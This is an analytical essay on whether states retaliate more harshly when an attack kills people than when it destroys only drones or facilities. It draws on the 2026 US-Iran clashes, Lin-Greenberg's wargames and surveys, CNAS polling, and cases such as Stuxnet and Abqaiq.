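The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a shaky ceasefire began in early April. Daily Sabah's *Iran claims downing US MQ-9 Reaper drone over Persian Gulf* reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had shot down an American MQ-9 drone on 26 May. Around the end of the month Iran shot down a smaller American drone, an MQ-1. On 30 and 31 May American fighter jets bombed Iranian radar and drone-control sites at Goruk and on Qeshm Island.

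US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave the MQ-1 as one of its reasons for the strikes. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) said that the drone was over international waters and that no American service members had been harmed. The strikes destroyed air defences, a ground control station and two attack drones that were threatening ships.

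As in June 2019, Trump was president, the opponent was Iran, the area was the same and no Americans had died. The MQ-1 was also far cheaper than the $200 million Global Hawk. An older model is worth about $4 million and a newer one tens of millions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials*. Yet American aircraft bombed Iran after the MQ-1 was lost, although Trump had cancelled the strike over the Global Hawk.

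The most likely reason is that the risk had changed. In 2019 bombing Iran could have started a war that Trump did not want. By May 2026 he had already fought one, and another raid on a radar station added little to that conflict. The number of people a strike would kill may also matter. The estimate in 2019 was 150 deaths, whereas control stations and radars can be hit with few people nearby, though CENTCOM gave no figure for Iranian casualties. Either explanation fits the two decisions better than a casualty threshold, which would have predicted restraint both times.

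It is less clear that the loss of the MQ-1 caused the strikes. CENTCOM listed the shootdown as only one of several "aggressive Iranian actions", and the attack drones alone would have been a reason to strike. On 5 June American forces shot down four Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz and then bombed coastal radar sites, although the drones had not hit anything. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, counted this as at least the fourth announced American strike on Iranian targets since the ceasefire began. The United States was bombing Iran so readily that it might have hit Goruk and Qeshm even if the MQ-1 had returned safely.

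The loss of an Apache helicopter on 8 June was more clearly connected to the response. An Iranian attack drone hit the helicopter off Oman, and an uncrewed boat picked up the two crew members about two hours later. Trump wrote that both were "safe and uninjured" but that the United States "must, of necessity, respond to this attack". American strikes began the next day. CBS News' *U.S. Apache helicopter shot down by Iran, Trump says* reports that an official said it was not clear whether the drone had hit the helicopter deliberately.

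Trump's "nevertheless" implies that he saw the crew's survival as a reason for restraint, but not a sufficient one. This is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold and fits a crew effect quite well, since an attack that the crew survived still led to a public promise of retaliation. The scale of the response supports a crew effect less well. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026), the targets were air defences, ground control stations and radars, much like those it had hit after losing the MQ-1. CENTCOM said the operation also responded to recent attacks on commercial ships.

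Later that month, on 26 June, the United States bombed missile and drone stores and radar sites in Iran after an attack drone hit the Singapore-flagged *Ever Lovely*, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes Iran in Response to Attack on Commercial Vessel* (2026). It struck again the next day after another drone hit a Panamanian-flagged tanker carrying more than two million barrels of oil. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Additional Strikes After Iran’s Latest Commercial Ship Attack* (2026) presented the second strikes as a response to Iran's failure to honour the ceasefire. An attack can therefore prompt retaliation because it breaks an agreement, regardless of what it destroys.

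### Whether repeated losses changed the response

The United States has lost enough drones in the war with Iran to test Lin-Greenberg's expectation that a state will respond more harshly once losses seriously weaken its forces. The Jerusalem Post reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that by September 2026 Iran had brought down at least 24 Reapers worth about $720 million and a $150 million MQ-4C Triton. American officials told The New York Times that by early December the United States had lost 69 drones in all, including roughly a quarter of its Reaper fleet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer*. The Pentagon called most of the information inaccurate.

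CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* reported that Iran shot down at least two MQ-1s in mid-September. CENTCOM declined to comment and announced no strike in response. There may still have been one, because the Pentagon has kept quiet about its losses and how often it bombs Iran. If the US did nothing, its response had become milder since May, even though total losses had grown.

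The pattern looked different in November. Iran shot down at least eight American drones, three of them within 72 hours, and in the second half of the month American planes repeatedly bombed air-defence and missile sites along the Iranian coast. But Iranian missiles and drones had also hit at least 15 merchant ships under American protection. The officials linked the bombing to a decision to respond with force to Iran's overall escalation, so the drone losses may have contributed little to that decision.

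The losses did affect the supply of drones. Stephen N R reports in *Hormuz turns into war zone* that the Pentagon has moved some from other regions to replace those it lost, and that the American strikes had not reduced attacks on shipping. Most of the time, the United States seems to have accepted the losses as part of the war. Larger losses coincided with heavier bombing in November, but that is weak evidence that one led to the other.

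On 4 December an F-16 went down over the strait. Trump said the pilot was fine and that it was unclear what had happened, according to Scripps News' *F-16 goes down over Strait of Hormuz* (2026). If Iran was responsible, the American reaction will be worth comparing with the reaction to the eight drones.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Counting the incidents in each cell would not show how often deaths lead to retaliation, because the incidents are not a random sample. The EC-121 shootdown is well known partly because Nixon did not retaliate, and the Gulf of Tonkin incident partly because Johnson did and a long war followed.

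Lin-Greenberg writes that the Soviet Union and China brought down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones during the Cold War. The United States often responded when the aircraft had crews, but usually only with strongly worded diplomatic messages. He also mentions American drones seized by China and Iran and Iranian drones shot down by Pakistan, none of which led to significant escalation. Few people remember these more ordinary incidents, and governments have probably hidden others.

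Missing cases can make retaliation look much more common than it is. Suppose states lost 210 drones, bombed the attacker after ten of these losses and did nothing after the other 200, a retaliation rate of about 5 percent. If historians know about all ten bombings but only 20 of the losses without retaliation, they will count ten retaliations in 30 incidents, a rate of 33 percent. Losses of crewed aircraft are harder to hide, so this error would make the retaliation rates for drones and crewed aircraft look closer than they are.

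### Attackers choose whether to kill

An attacker that fears retaliation has a reason to avoid killing anyone. Iran said it spared the P-8 in 2019, and it gave warning before its missiles hit Al-Asad in 2020 and Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025. Such signals can soften a response by themselves, and may have done so in 2019.

The same habit can also hide a real threshold. Suppose Norland has two hostile neighbours. Sudland is weak and afraid of Norland, so it only destroys empty radar stations. Westland has nuclear weapons and sometimes kills Norland's soldiers. Norland holds back against Sudland because nobody has died, and against Westland because it fears a nuclear war. Anyone comparing the incidents would find that deaths made no difference, although Norland would have bombed Sudland if Sudland had killed even one soldier.

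Something like this probably affects the top left cell of the table, which includes the Soviet Union and North Korea. North Korea had China as an ally and an army close to Seoul. The militias in Iraq, the group for which deaths made the clearest difference, were much weaker.

States also fire at drones more readily than at crewed planes. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, the MIT News article on Lin-Greenberg's work, notes that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, however, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Governments therefore lose drones in minor encounters that would have ended peacefully had a pilot been aboard. They may react more mildly to those losses partly because the dispute was less serious, and not only because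 nobody died.

### Wars already under way

Retaliation is hard to identify during a war. In the first weeks of the war with Iran, more than a dozen Reapers were lost to Iranian missiles or to fire that hit them on the ground, according to ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026). The United States was bombing Iran throughout, so no one can tell which strikes, if any, happened because of the drone losses.

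An ongoing war can bias the comparison in either direction. A government that is already fighting may treat the loss of one more drone as routine, as the United States seems to have done over Yemen. It may also retaliate more easily, as the United States did in May 2026, because its aircraft are in place, its generals have chosen the targets and it has already decided to go to war. The mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* is also a wartime case, since the United States had been escorting ships through the Iran-Iraq War for nine months and had already attacked Iranian platforms once.

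Lin-Greenberg's theory mainly concerns crises short of war, and he calls its trends "probabilistic rather than deterministic". The retaliation of 2026 is therefore compatible with his theory, while the lack of response over Yemen does little to confirm it. Peacetime attacks by an opponent that the victim could safely have bombed are better historical tests. Apart from the militia attacks, there are very few of them, and the table includes no pair in which the same attacker destroyed a drone and a crewed aircraft in the same circumstances.

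## Wargames and surveys

No two real incidents are similar enough to isolate how a death affects retaliation, so researchers use hypothetical ones. They give similar groups of people the same scenario, change only what was lost or who died, and compare the responses. Most of these experiments have used American participants, and no participant's choices had real consequences.

### Seven teams and one lost aircraft

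*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) describes wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017 to test his theory of remote-controlled restraint. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Half of the participants had worked with drones or air defences.

Each team played planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional American ally, disputes a resource-rich border region with its autocratic neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response plan for their commander. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to deal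 with a counter-attack.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three teams that had lost a crew did.

All four drone teams still chose to respond. One asked diplomats to condemn Katunia and moved future flights away from the border. Another proposed a condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later drones, a threat of sanctions, and a warning that the United States would use force if Katunia attacked again. A third chose a diplomatic protest and a higher military alert, and the fourth chose a show of force.

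Of the teams that had lost a crew, one planned to bomb military hangars and another planned to bomb a single missile launcher. The third planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies and to attack any forces that got in their way.

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven.

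This calculation is only an illustration. Lin-Greenberg draws no statistical inference from seven games and says that hundreds would be ideal. The result is also fragile. If the recovery mission does not count as a strike, only two teams recommended strikes, and the chance that both would be among the three that lost a crew is 1 in 7. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, one of the drone teams first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled on a show of force. If it had kept to its first plan, four teams would have recommended strikes, and the chance that these would include all three that lost a crew is 4 in 35, or about 1 in 9.

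The choice of targets helps to separate the effect of deaths suffered from the effect of deaths inflicted. The team that bombed hangars first considered the missile launchers, but these were hard to find and hitting them could have killed Katunians. Drone teams worried about killing Katunians could also have bombed the hangars, but none did. This suggests that the deaths they would inflict were not the drone teams' only reason for holding back. But one drone team expected Katunia to respond to any strike, so fear of a counter-attack could also explain its choice.

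### What the teams argued about

Lin-Greenberg had predicted how the discussions would differ as well as the plans. If the instrumental argument was right, teams that had lost a crew would talk more about weakening Katunia's forces and protecting America's reputation. If anger mattered, they would talk more about punishment. Note-takers recorded the following:

| Plan or concern | Drone teams (of 4) | Teams that lost a crew (of 3) |
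|---|---|---|
| Recommended strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Feared that retaliation would cause escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Feared looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Planned a military recovery of wreckage or bodies | 1 (only "if easy") | 2 |

The prediction about reputation failed. The drone teams worried about looking weak about as often as the others did. One player said, "Yes, they destroyed only material, but we need to deter future activity." Concern for reputation therefore can't explain why only the teams that lost a crew wanted to bomb Katunia, though it may explain why no drone team recommended doing nothing.

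Every team in one group wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, and no team in the other did. This is weaker evidence for the instrumental argument than it seems, because a team that has decided to bomb an air-defence site will naturally say that it wants to weaken the enemy's air defences. The military threat was also the same in every game, since Katunia had the same missiles and had just used them. The teams differed in how much they minded another loss. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", while nobody mentioned the price of the MC-12.

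Two of the three teams that had lost a crew were visibly angry. An Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams made jokes, including a suggestion to send Katunia a bill. Lin-Greenberg points out that no one spoke of "vengeance" or "reprisal", perhaps because of their training in the law of war, so people may have been angrier than the notes show.

The remaining team recommended a strike without expressing a wish to punish Katunia. A cyber operations officer on the team wanted to move forces into position and attack only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. An aviator replied that failing to respond would suggest that Katunia could shoot down Americans who had not violated its airspace. An Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites, and the team compromised on one launcher. A team apparently did not need to be angry to recommend a strike, but the deaths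 still shaped this team's argument, because it wanted to deter the killing of Americans and not just the destruction of aircraft.

Two teams also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew that this violated international law and might lead to fighting. One Air Force officer called it "an automatic choice". Neither anger nor deterrence fully explains this decision. A death can therefore escalate a crisis even if nobody wants to retaliate. A Russian marine died on a similar mission in 2015, when rebels fired on the party searching for the crew of the Su-24.

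### Killed, captured or rescued

Everyone aboard the MC-12 died in the games, so the results could not show whether players were responding to the deaths or to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even if the pilot survived.

Lin-Greenberg's dissertation gives detailed results for 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public. In the scenario, a missile shoots down a U-2 spy plane or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace. Respondents chose a response from the six-step scale without cyberattacks, where 1 is no action and 5 is a limited air strike on the missile site.

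| Loss | Officers: average score | Officers choosing an air strike | Public: average score | Public choosing an air strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 4.24 | 57% | 3.49 | 27% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 3.74 | 26% | 3.44 | 21% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 3.68 | 32% | 3.22 | 16% |
| Global Hawk drone | 3.11 | 21% | 2.57 | 8% |

(The public figures combine two versions of the story, one with a weak opponent and one with a strong one. The dissertation prints an average of 3.87 for officers whose pilot was rescued, but its own count of their answers gives 3.68.)

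The average scores support a crew effect. Among the public, the score was 0.27 lower if the pilot was rescued than if he died, and another 0.65 lower if the aircraft was a drone. The presence of a crew therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the difference in score between a dead pilot and a lost drone. Among officers, the two differences were about equal.

Support for air strikes looks different. After a death, 57 percent of officers chose a strike, compared with 32 percent after a rescue and 21 percent after the loss of a drone. The last two figures represent six and four officers out of 19, so the difference between them could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, having a crew aboard moves officers from protests towards sanctions and shows of force, while a death makes many of them willing to launch an air strike. The presence of a crew would then affect the response as a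 whole, but military retaliation would have something closer to a casualty threshold.

A death would still not be a strict threshold for retaliation, since about a fifth of the officers would have bombed the missile site over a drone and more than two-fifths would not have done so over a dead pilot. The public's answers also look more gradual, with support for a strike falling at each step.

Respondents explained their choices in their own words, and Lin-Greenberg classified their reasons. Among the public, 37 percent of those who read about the drone cited the low stakes of the shootdown, compared with 8 percent of those who read that the pilot had been rescued and 1 percent of those who read that he had died. "No Blood, No Foul", one person wrote about the drone. An Air Force lieutenant colonel argued instead that the presence of a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response", although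 a death would be far more tragic.

Capturing a pilot can increase the demand for action while making an air strike less attractive. Against a weak opponent, the public wanted about as strong a response to a captured pilot as to a dead one. Officers were much less likely to choose a strike after a capture than after a death, and one pointed out that the aim was to get the pilot back, which an attack would probably not achieve.

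### The CNAS survey

The gap was bigger in the 2016 survey by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where 23 percent of the sample of the American public supported escalation after the loss of a drone and 64 percent after the loss of a crewed aircraft. The 259 people in this sample came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks whose users tend to be younger and more liberal than other Americans.

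The wording of the question probably widened the gap. CNAS asked people whether they approved of shooting down the opponent's next military plane "whether unmanned or manned", so people whose side had lost a drone had to consider a response that might kill a pilot. They could refuse because nobody on their own side had died, because they did not want to kill anyone, or because the exchange seemed unfair. Support might have been much higher if CNAS had asked about shooting down only a drone, in line with Schelling's advice about matching the offence.

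CNAS also surveyed 656 people with more knowledge of the subject, reached through email, the web and social media. Almost half had served in the military, and 46 percent had worked with drones. CNAS reports that their answers about escalation were extremely close to those of the American public. *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, from the military communications association AFCEA, gives figures of 23 percent after an attack on a drone and 67 percent after an attack on a crewed aircraft. It does not identify the respondents, but they are probably the more knowledgeable group, since the figures differ from the public's.

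CNAS found across its samples that people who had served in the military were more willing than others to escalate over a drone, but no more willing over a crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that they are more likely to regard the attack itself as hostile, even if nobody dies. Lin-Greenberg's figures fit this, since officers were more than twice as likely as the public to choose an air strike after the loss of a drone. A government that listens mainly to its generals might therefore be more willing to retaliate for an attack that kills nobody than one that listens mainly to voters.

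### Respondents outside the United States

The most direct evidence from another country partly conflicts with the American results. CNAS asked 263 people in India the same questions, also through Mechanical Turk. Respondents were somewhat more willing to escalate after losing a crewed aircraft than a drone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone.

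CNAS thinks this may reflect India's long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir, which could have made Indians more used to border clashes and more willing to respond to small ones. That is plausible, but one online sample can't establish it. If CNAS is right, the American pattern may exist partly because the United States usually loses its drones far from home, over territory it does not claim.

About 16 percent of the CNAS experts (102 people) came from outside the United States, and they answered much as the Americans did. But they had found the survey through an American think tank, so they probably had more in common with American experts than with the public or officers in their own countries.

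Lin-Greenberg had not run his games with foreign officers when Military Times interviewed him for *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). A retired Chinese officer had sounded to him much like an American one, but one conversation is weak evidence. In 2022 he still listed games with foreign players and civilian officials as future research. The wargame result therefore covers only Americans with military experience.

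### Deaths from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are useful for studying casualty thresholds because researchers can describe the same kind of attack as causing financial loss in one scenario and deaths in another, with no aircraft or crew involved. They have found three different patterns.

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* comes closest to identifying a threshold. In the study, 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It reports that only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and that anger linked the attack to the desire to retaliate. This is better evidence for the emotional explanation than the wargames provide, because the sample is far larger and covers three countries. But the attackers were terrorists, whom people may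 want to punish more than they would a foreign military.

Two political scientists, Leal and Musgrave, found a more gradual relationship, according to Inkstick's *Ladder theory part II*. They write that "there is no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack". People wanted harsher retaliation as the harm increased, and the harshest when many people had died. But they wanted about the same retaliation for billions of dollars of economic damage as for several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less.

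If that is correct, a drone may provoke little anger because it is a small loss, not because it is a machine. Even a $200 million Global Hawk costs far less than the damage in the scenario. A strict casualty threshold implies the same response to both losses, since neither kills anyone, but the graded version of the claim allows the responses to differ. The presence of people in the target also does not easily explain a strong response to purely economic damage.

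*Responding to Uncertainty* reports a survey experiment that found no such relationship. The experiment varied the means of attack, its effects, its timing and how certain it was who had carried it out. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and whether the attack was covert mattered most. This is consistent with the October 2015 case, when nobody admitted to owning the drone that Turkey shot down, though the doubt there was about who owned the drone, not who attacked it.

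The studies may disagree because they used different scenarios. If most respondents already want to retaliate for the mildest attack in a survey, a worse attack can't increase support much. Together, the experiments suggest that deaths often increase support for retaliation, but that very large material losses can have a similar effect.

### Tripwire troops

Schelling expected the deaths of American troops in West Berlin to force Washington into a war. Surveys have since tested whether stationing troops in an ally's territory makes Americans more willing to fight for it, and have found less support for this idea than strategists assumed.

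In a survey described in Good Authority's article on American troops in South Korea, respondents read about an attack on another country and said whether the United States should intervene. In the results that Hot Air (2018) reprinted, support was only about 3 percentage points higher when tens of thousands of American troops were stationed there than when none were. A few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty and UN Security Council approval each raised support by about 5 points.

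However, this survey varied only whether troops were present, not whether the attack killed them. Good Authority notes that deaths might have produced a stronger reaction. The result is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of troops commits the public to war, but not against Schelling's claim about what would follow if they died.

In *The tripwire effect* (2023), which deals more directly with attacks on troops, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward used two kinds of survey experiment to examine whether such attacks create strong pressure at home for further military intervention. In an earlier working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), they suggested that attacks might do so because people could want revenge or fear for the country's reputation. But in research on wars already under way, such as Mueller's, casualties reduced support for continuing to fight.

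The Cato Institute's *Tripwires Public Opinion War*, a podcast with the two researchers, presents their surveys as undermining the logic of tripwires. The think tank generally favours fewer American commitments abroad, so it has reason to welcome this conclusion.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the drone experiments, because the proposed responses are so different. Lin-Greenberg's respondents were choosing whether to bomb one missile site, whereas a tripwire is supposed to bring a country into a war that could kill thousands of its people. A few deaths may be enough to justify the smaller response but not the larger one. Poast and Reiter also doubt that small forces deter an attack in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021), but that is a separate question from how the public would react to an attack.

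Military planners seem to think risking lives signals commitment. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, teams planned a show of force after a rogue state launched a long-range missile. They could send a crewed B-2 bomber or an uncrewed aircraft with similar abilities. Military Times reports that some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", and many asked to send both.

### Readier to shoot down drones

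Lin-Greenberg tested his prediction of "amplified aggression" by reversing the roles and asking officers to decide what to do about someone else's aircraft. He told them that an enemy attack aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and was not answering radio calls. Half read that it was a crewed Su-25 jet, and half that it was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone.

In Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, 51 percent of the officers facing the drone said they would shoot it down, compared with 10 percent of those facing the jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 percent. When CNAS asked a similar question about aircraft in disputed territory, 72 percent of its American public sample said they would shoot down a drone and 45 percent said they would shoot down a crewed aircraft.

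The wargame teams reasoned in the same way. When the intruder had a pilot, they looked for innocent explanations, such as a broken radio or a pilot who wanted to defect. They sent fighters to intercept the aircraft and usually planned warning shots before firing at it. Teams facing a drone were quicker to assume it was hostile and often skipped the warnings. This was partly practical, because a drone has no pilot aboard to notice a warning shot. But players also said they did not want to kill anyone, and one described shooting down a drone as a "non-escalation".

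Some players understood that an enemy could reason like this about American drones. When one team discussed sending a drone near the Katunian border, a member predicted that the United States would "likely let it slide" if Katunia shot it down. Another team considered sending a crewed aircraft, partly because Katunia would be more reluctant to fire at it.

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg brings these findings together and argues that drones make leaders more willing to use military force but that the resulting clashes are less likely to grow into larger conflicts. According to MIT SHASS, he also warns of a "moral hazard", because leaders who see little downside to using drones may get into more confrontations.

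Amer Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, admires the experiments but objects that Lin-Greenberg studies one incident at a time and never adds up "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a verdict on overall violence. This is a serious gap, and the survey figures show why it matters. Suppose that the share of people who would shoot down an aircraft is the chance of a shootdown, and that the share who would retaliate is the chance of retaliation. Multiplying them gives the chance that an encounter leads to both:

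| Survey | Aircraft | Would shoot it down | Would retaliate for its loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg, officers | Drone | 51% | 21% | 11% |
| Lin-Greenberg, officers | Crewed, pilot dies | 10% | 57% | 6% |
| Lin-Greenberg, public | Drone | 36% | 8% | 3% |
| Lin-Greenberg, public | Crewed, pilot dies | 9% | 27% | 2% |
| CNAS, US public | Drone | 72% | 23% | 17% |
| CNAS, US public | Crewed | 45% | 64% | 29% |

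The officers' answers imply that sending drones would lead to more retaliation than sending crewed aircraft, because the officers were five times as likely to shoot down a drone. The CNAS answers imply the opposite. This calculation is crude, since the share of respondents who choose an action is not the probability that a state will take it. Also, the aircraft that respondents shot down in Lin-Greenberg's surveys was in a more threatening position than the one they lost. The calculation also leaves out the extra flights that states make because they risk less by sending drones. But it shows that milder responses to each loss do not guarantee less violence overall.

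Alnajar also mentions a real case that fits the crew effect. In February 2018 Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences after losing an F-16 fighter, even though the pilot survived. A strict casualty threshold would not have predicted such a large response.

### What hypothetical choices leave out

Participants in wargames and surveys do not suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that low stakes and short timelines might make players more willing to take risks than in a real crisis. This would probably inflate the number of strikes in every game, so it does not by itself explain the gap between the two kinds of team. Low stakes could still widen the gap if deaths made players feel they ought to sound tough, knowing that nobody would have to carry out the plan.

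The players were also advisers, not leaders. A president has to think about elections, allies and other crises, and can ask for options the planners did not prefer. Most respondents to public surveys, by contrast, have never had to consider what an air strike involves. Agreement between officers and the public makes the basic pattern more credible, but neither group makes the final decision.

Survey respondents may also infer more from the word "drone" than the experimenter intends. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that surveys may overstate how much drones increase support for starting a conflict, because leaders do not choose their weapons at random. Similarly, if respondents to questions about retaliation assume that governments send drones on less important missions than they send pilots on, they may want a milder response because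 the mission seems less important. Telling everyone that the mission was identical reduces this problem, but people may not entirely believe it.

Each experiment also presents a single attack. No team in the Dakastan games lost a second drone, so the games can't show at what point repeated losses would lead a team to respond with force. One team had already threatened to use force the next time.

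In real crises, the United States has been both less and more willing to use force than the teams in the games. Every team that lost four airmen planned to use force, but the United States did not attack North Korea after losing 31 men in 1969 or Iraq after losing 37 in 1987. North Korea was a dangerous opponent and Iraq had apologised, while Katunia was a fictional state that could not hit back. In June 2019 the United States came close to bombing Iran over the loss of a drone, although no drone team recommended a strike. Trump's advisers had watched weeks of attacks on tankers and other drones, and a 30-minute game about an invented country could not reproduce the pressure they were under to respond.

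## Attacks on fixed facilities

Almost every case and experiment so far has involved an aircraft or a ship, but a data centre is more like an oil refinery or a uranium enrichment plant. These facilities have staff, and they stand on a state's own territory, so a missile that hits one also violates that state's sovereignty. States usually lose drones abroad or over disputed water. A data centre can also cost far more than a drone. The Global Hawk cost about $200 million, while Stargate, the campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, costs $30 billion, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An air force can often replace a lost drone with another from its fleet, but the owner of a wrecked plant may need months or years to rebuild it.

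If the instrumental argument is right, the higher cost and slower repair of fixed facilities should lead to a harsher response even if nobody dies. But none of the five attacks in the table led the victim to carry out a deadly strike that it announced as retaliation.

| Attack | Damage | Deaths at the site | Did the victim know the attacker? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Natanz, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | None | Not at first | No military response; probably cyberattacks on American banks |
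| Abqaiq and Khurais, Saudi Arabia, September 2019 | More than half of Saudi oil output, for days | None | Disputed; Saudi Arabia blamed Iran | US sanctions, extra troops and reportedly a cyberattack |
| Sabotage at Natanz, April 2021 | Power supply and many centrifuges | None | Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially confirm it | Enrichment to 60 percent |
| US strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Severe | None reported | Yes | Missiles at an American base, after a warning |
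| Amazon data centres, UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Two sites hit directly, one damaged | None reported | Yes | No separate retaliation announced |

### Sabotage at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's plant at Natanz. It changed their speed until many broke, while the operators' screens continued to show normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 machines in late 2009 and early 2010, and its engineers seem to have suspected faulty parts. Iran's initial inaction is not evidence of restraint, because the government apparently didn't know it had been attacked.

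A Belarusian security firm found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. That November, Iranian President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with physical force. In 2012 and 2013, hackers working for the Revolutionary Guards flooded the websites of American banks with traffic to make them unusable. An internal document from the US National Security Agency, leaked by Edward Snowden, described this as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. If so, Iran answered one cyberattack with another, which Schelling would have called replying in the same currency. But by then Iran had also faced harsher sanctions and a cyberattack on its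 oil industry, so Stuxnet was probably only part of the reason.

On 11 April 2021, an explosion destroyed the power supply to the underground enrichment hall at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, and Israeli media reported that the Mossad intelligence service was responsible. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, up from 20 percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as a response to the sabotage. Also on 13 April, an attack slightly damaged an Israeli-owned cargo ship off the UAE. Israeli officials blamed Iran, but the two countries had been attacking each other's ships for some time, so the attack may have been unrelated to Natanz.

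The six-step scale has no step for higher enrichment. Enrichment involves no force, so it counts as restraint, but it worried Israel much more than a damaged cargo ship did. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and Israel and the United States cited the programme's progress when they bombed it. A response without force can therefore make a war more likely.

Iran had reacted similarly to a killing a few months earlier. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist who had led Iran's past research on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel, and within days its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent. Legislators had been working on the law before he died, so it was not purely a response to the killing. Still, Iran blamed Israel for both the killing and the later explosion, which killed nobody, and it answered both mainly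 by enriching uranium further. There is no sign in these two cases that deaths made a large difference to Iran's response.

### Half of Saudi Arabia's oil

The attack on Abqaiq in September 2019 killed nobody but did far more economic damage. Drones and cruise missiles hit the oil-processing plant there and the Khurais oil field, stopping production of about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly 5 percent of the world's supply. Oil prices rose by almost 15 percent when markets reopened.

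The Houthis claimed responsibility for the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. UN investigators later concluded that the Houthis probably had not launched the attack. President Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded", then pointed out that the attack had been on Saudi Arabia, not on Americans. According to Defense Secretary Mark Esper, the troops required were a reason not to strike. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank, sent air defences and about 3,000 troops to Saudi Arabia, and reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iran.

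Saudi Arabia had a large, modern air force but did not bomb Iran. The lack of deaths may have made this easier, but Saudi leaders also had to consider their other oil plants, which were just as exposed. The national oil company restored production within weeks, and a second attack might have done more lasting harm. An attack on an expensive facility can therefore make its owner more cautious, because the owner usually has others that the enemy has not yet hit. Saudi officials were still worried about this in 2026, when they complained to Washington that Emirati strikes on Iran's energy industry could provoke attacks on facilities across the region, according to JNS's *UAE pounded Iran with dozens of airstrikes during war* (2026).

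A deadly attack on an oil facility brought a faster military response. In January 2022 the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles, killing three workers at a fuel depot. The Saudi-led coalition, which included the UAE, bombed the Yemeni capital within a day and killed more than a dozen people. This is consistent with a casualty threshold, but the coalition had already been bombing Yemen for almost seven years, and the Houthis were a much less dangerous opponent than Iran.

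### The missiles at Al Udeid

The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025, nine days into an Israeli air campaign that had killed hundreds of Iranians. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran had expected an attack and reported no deaths at the three sites. American officials disagreed about whether the strikes had delayed the nuclear programme by months or years.

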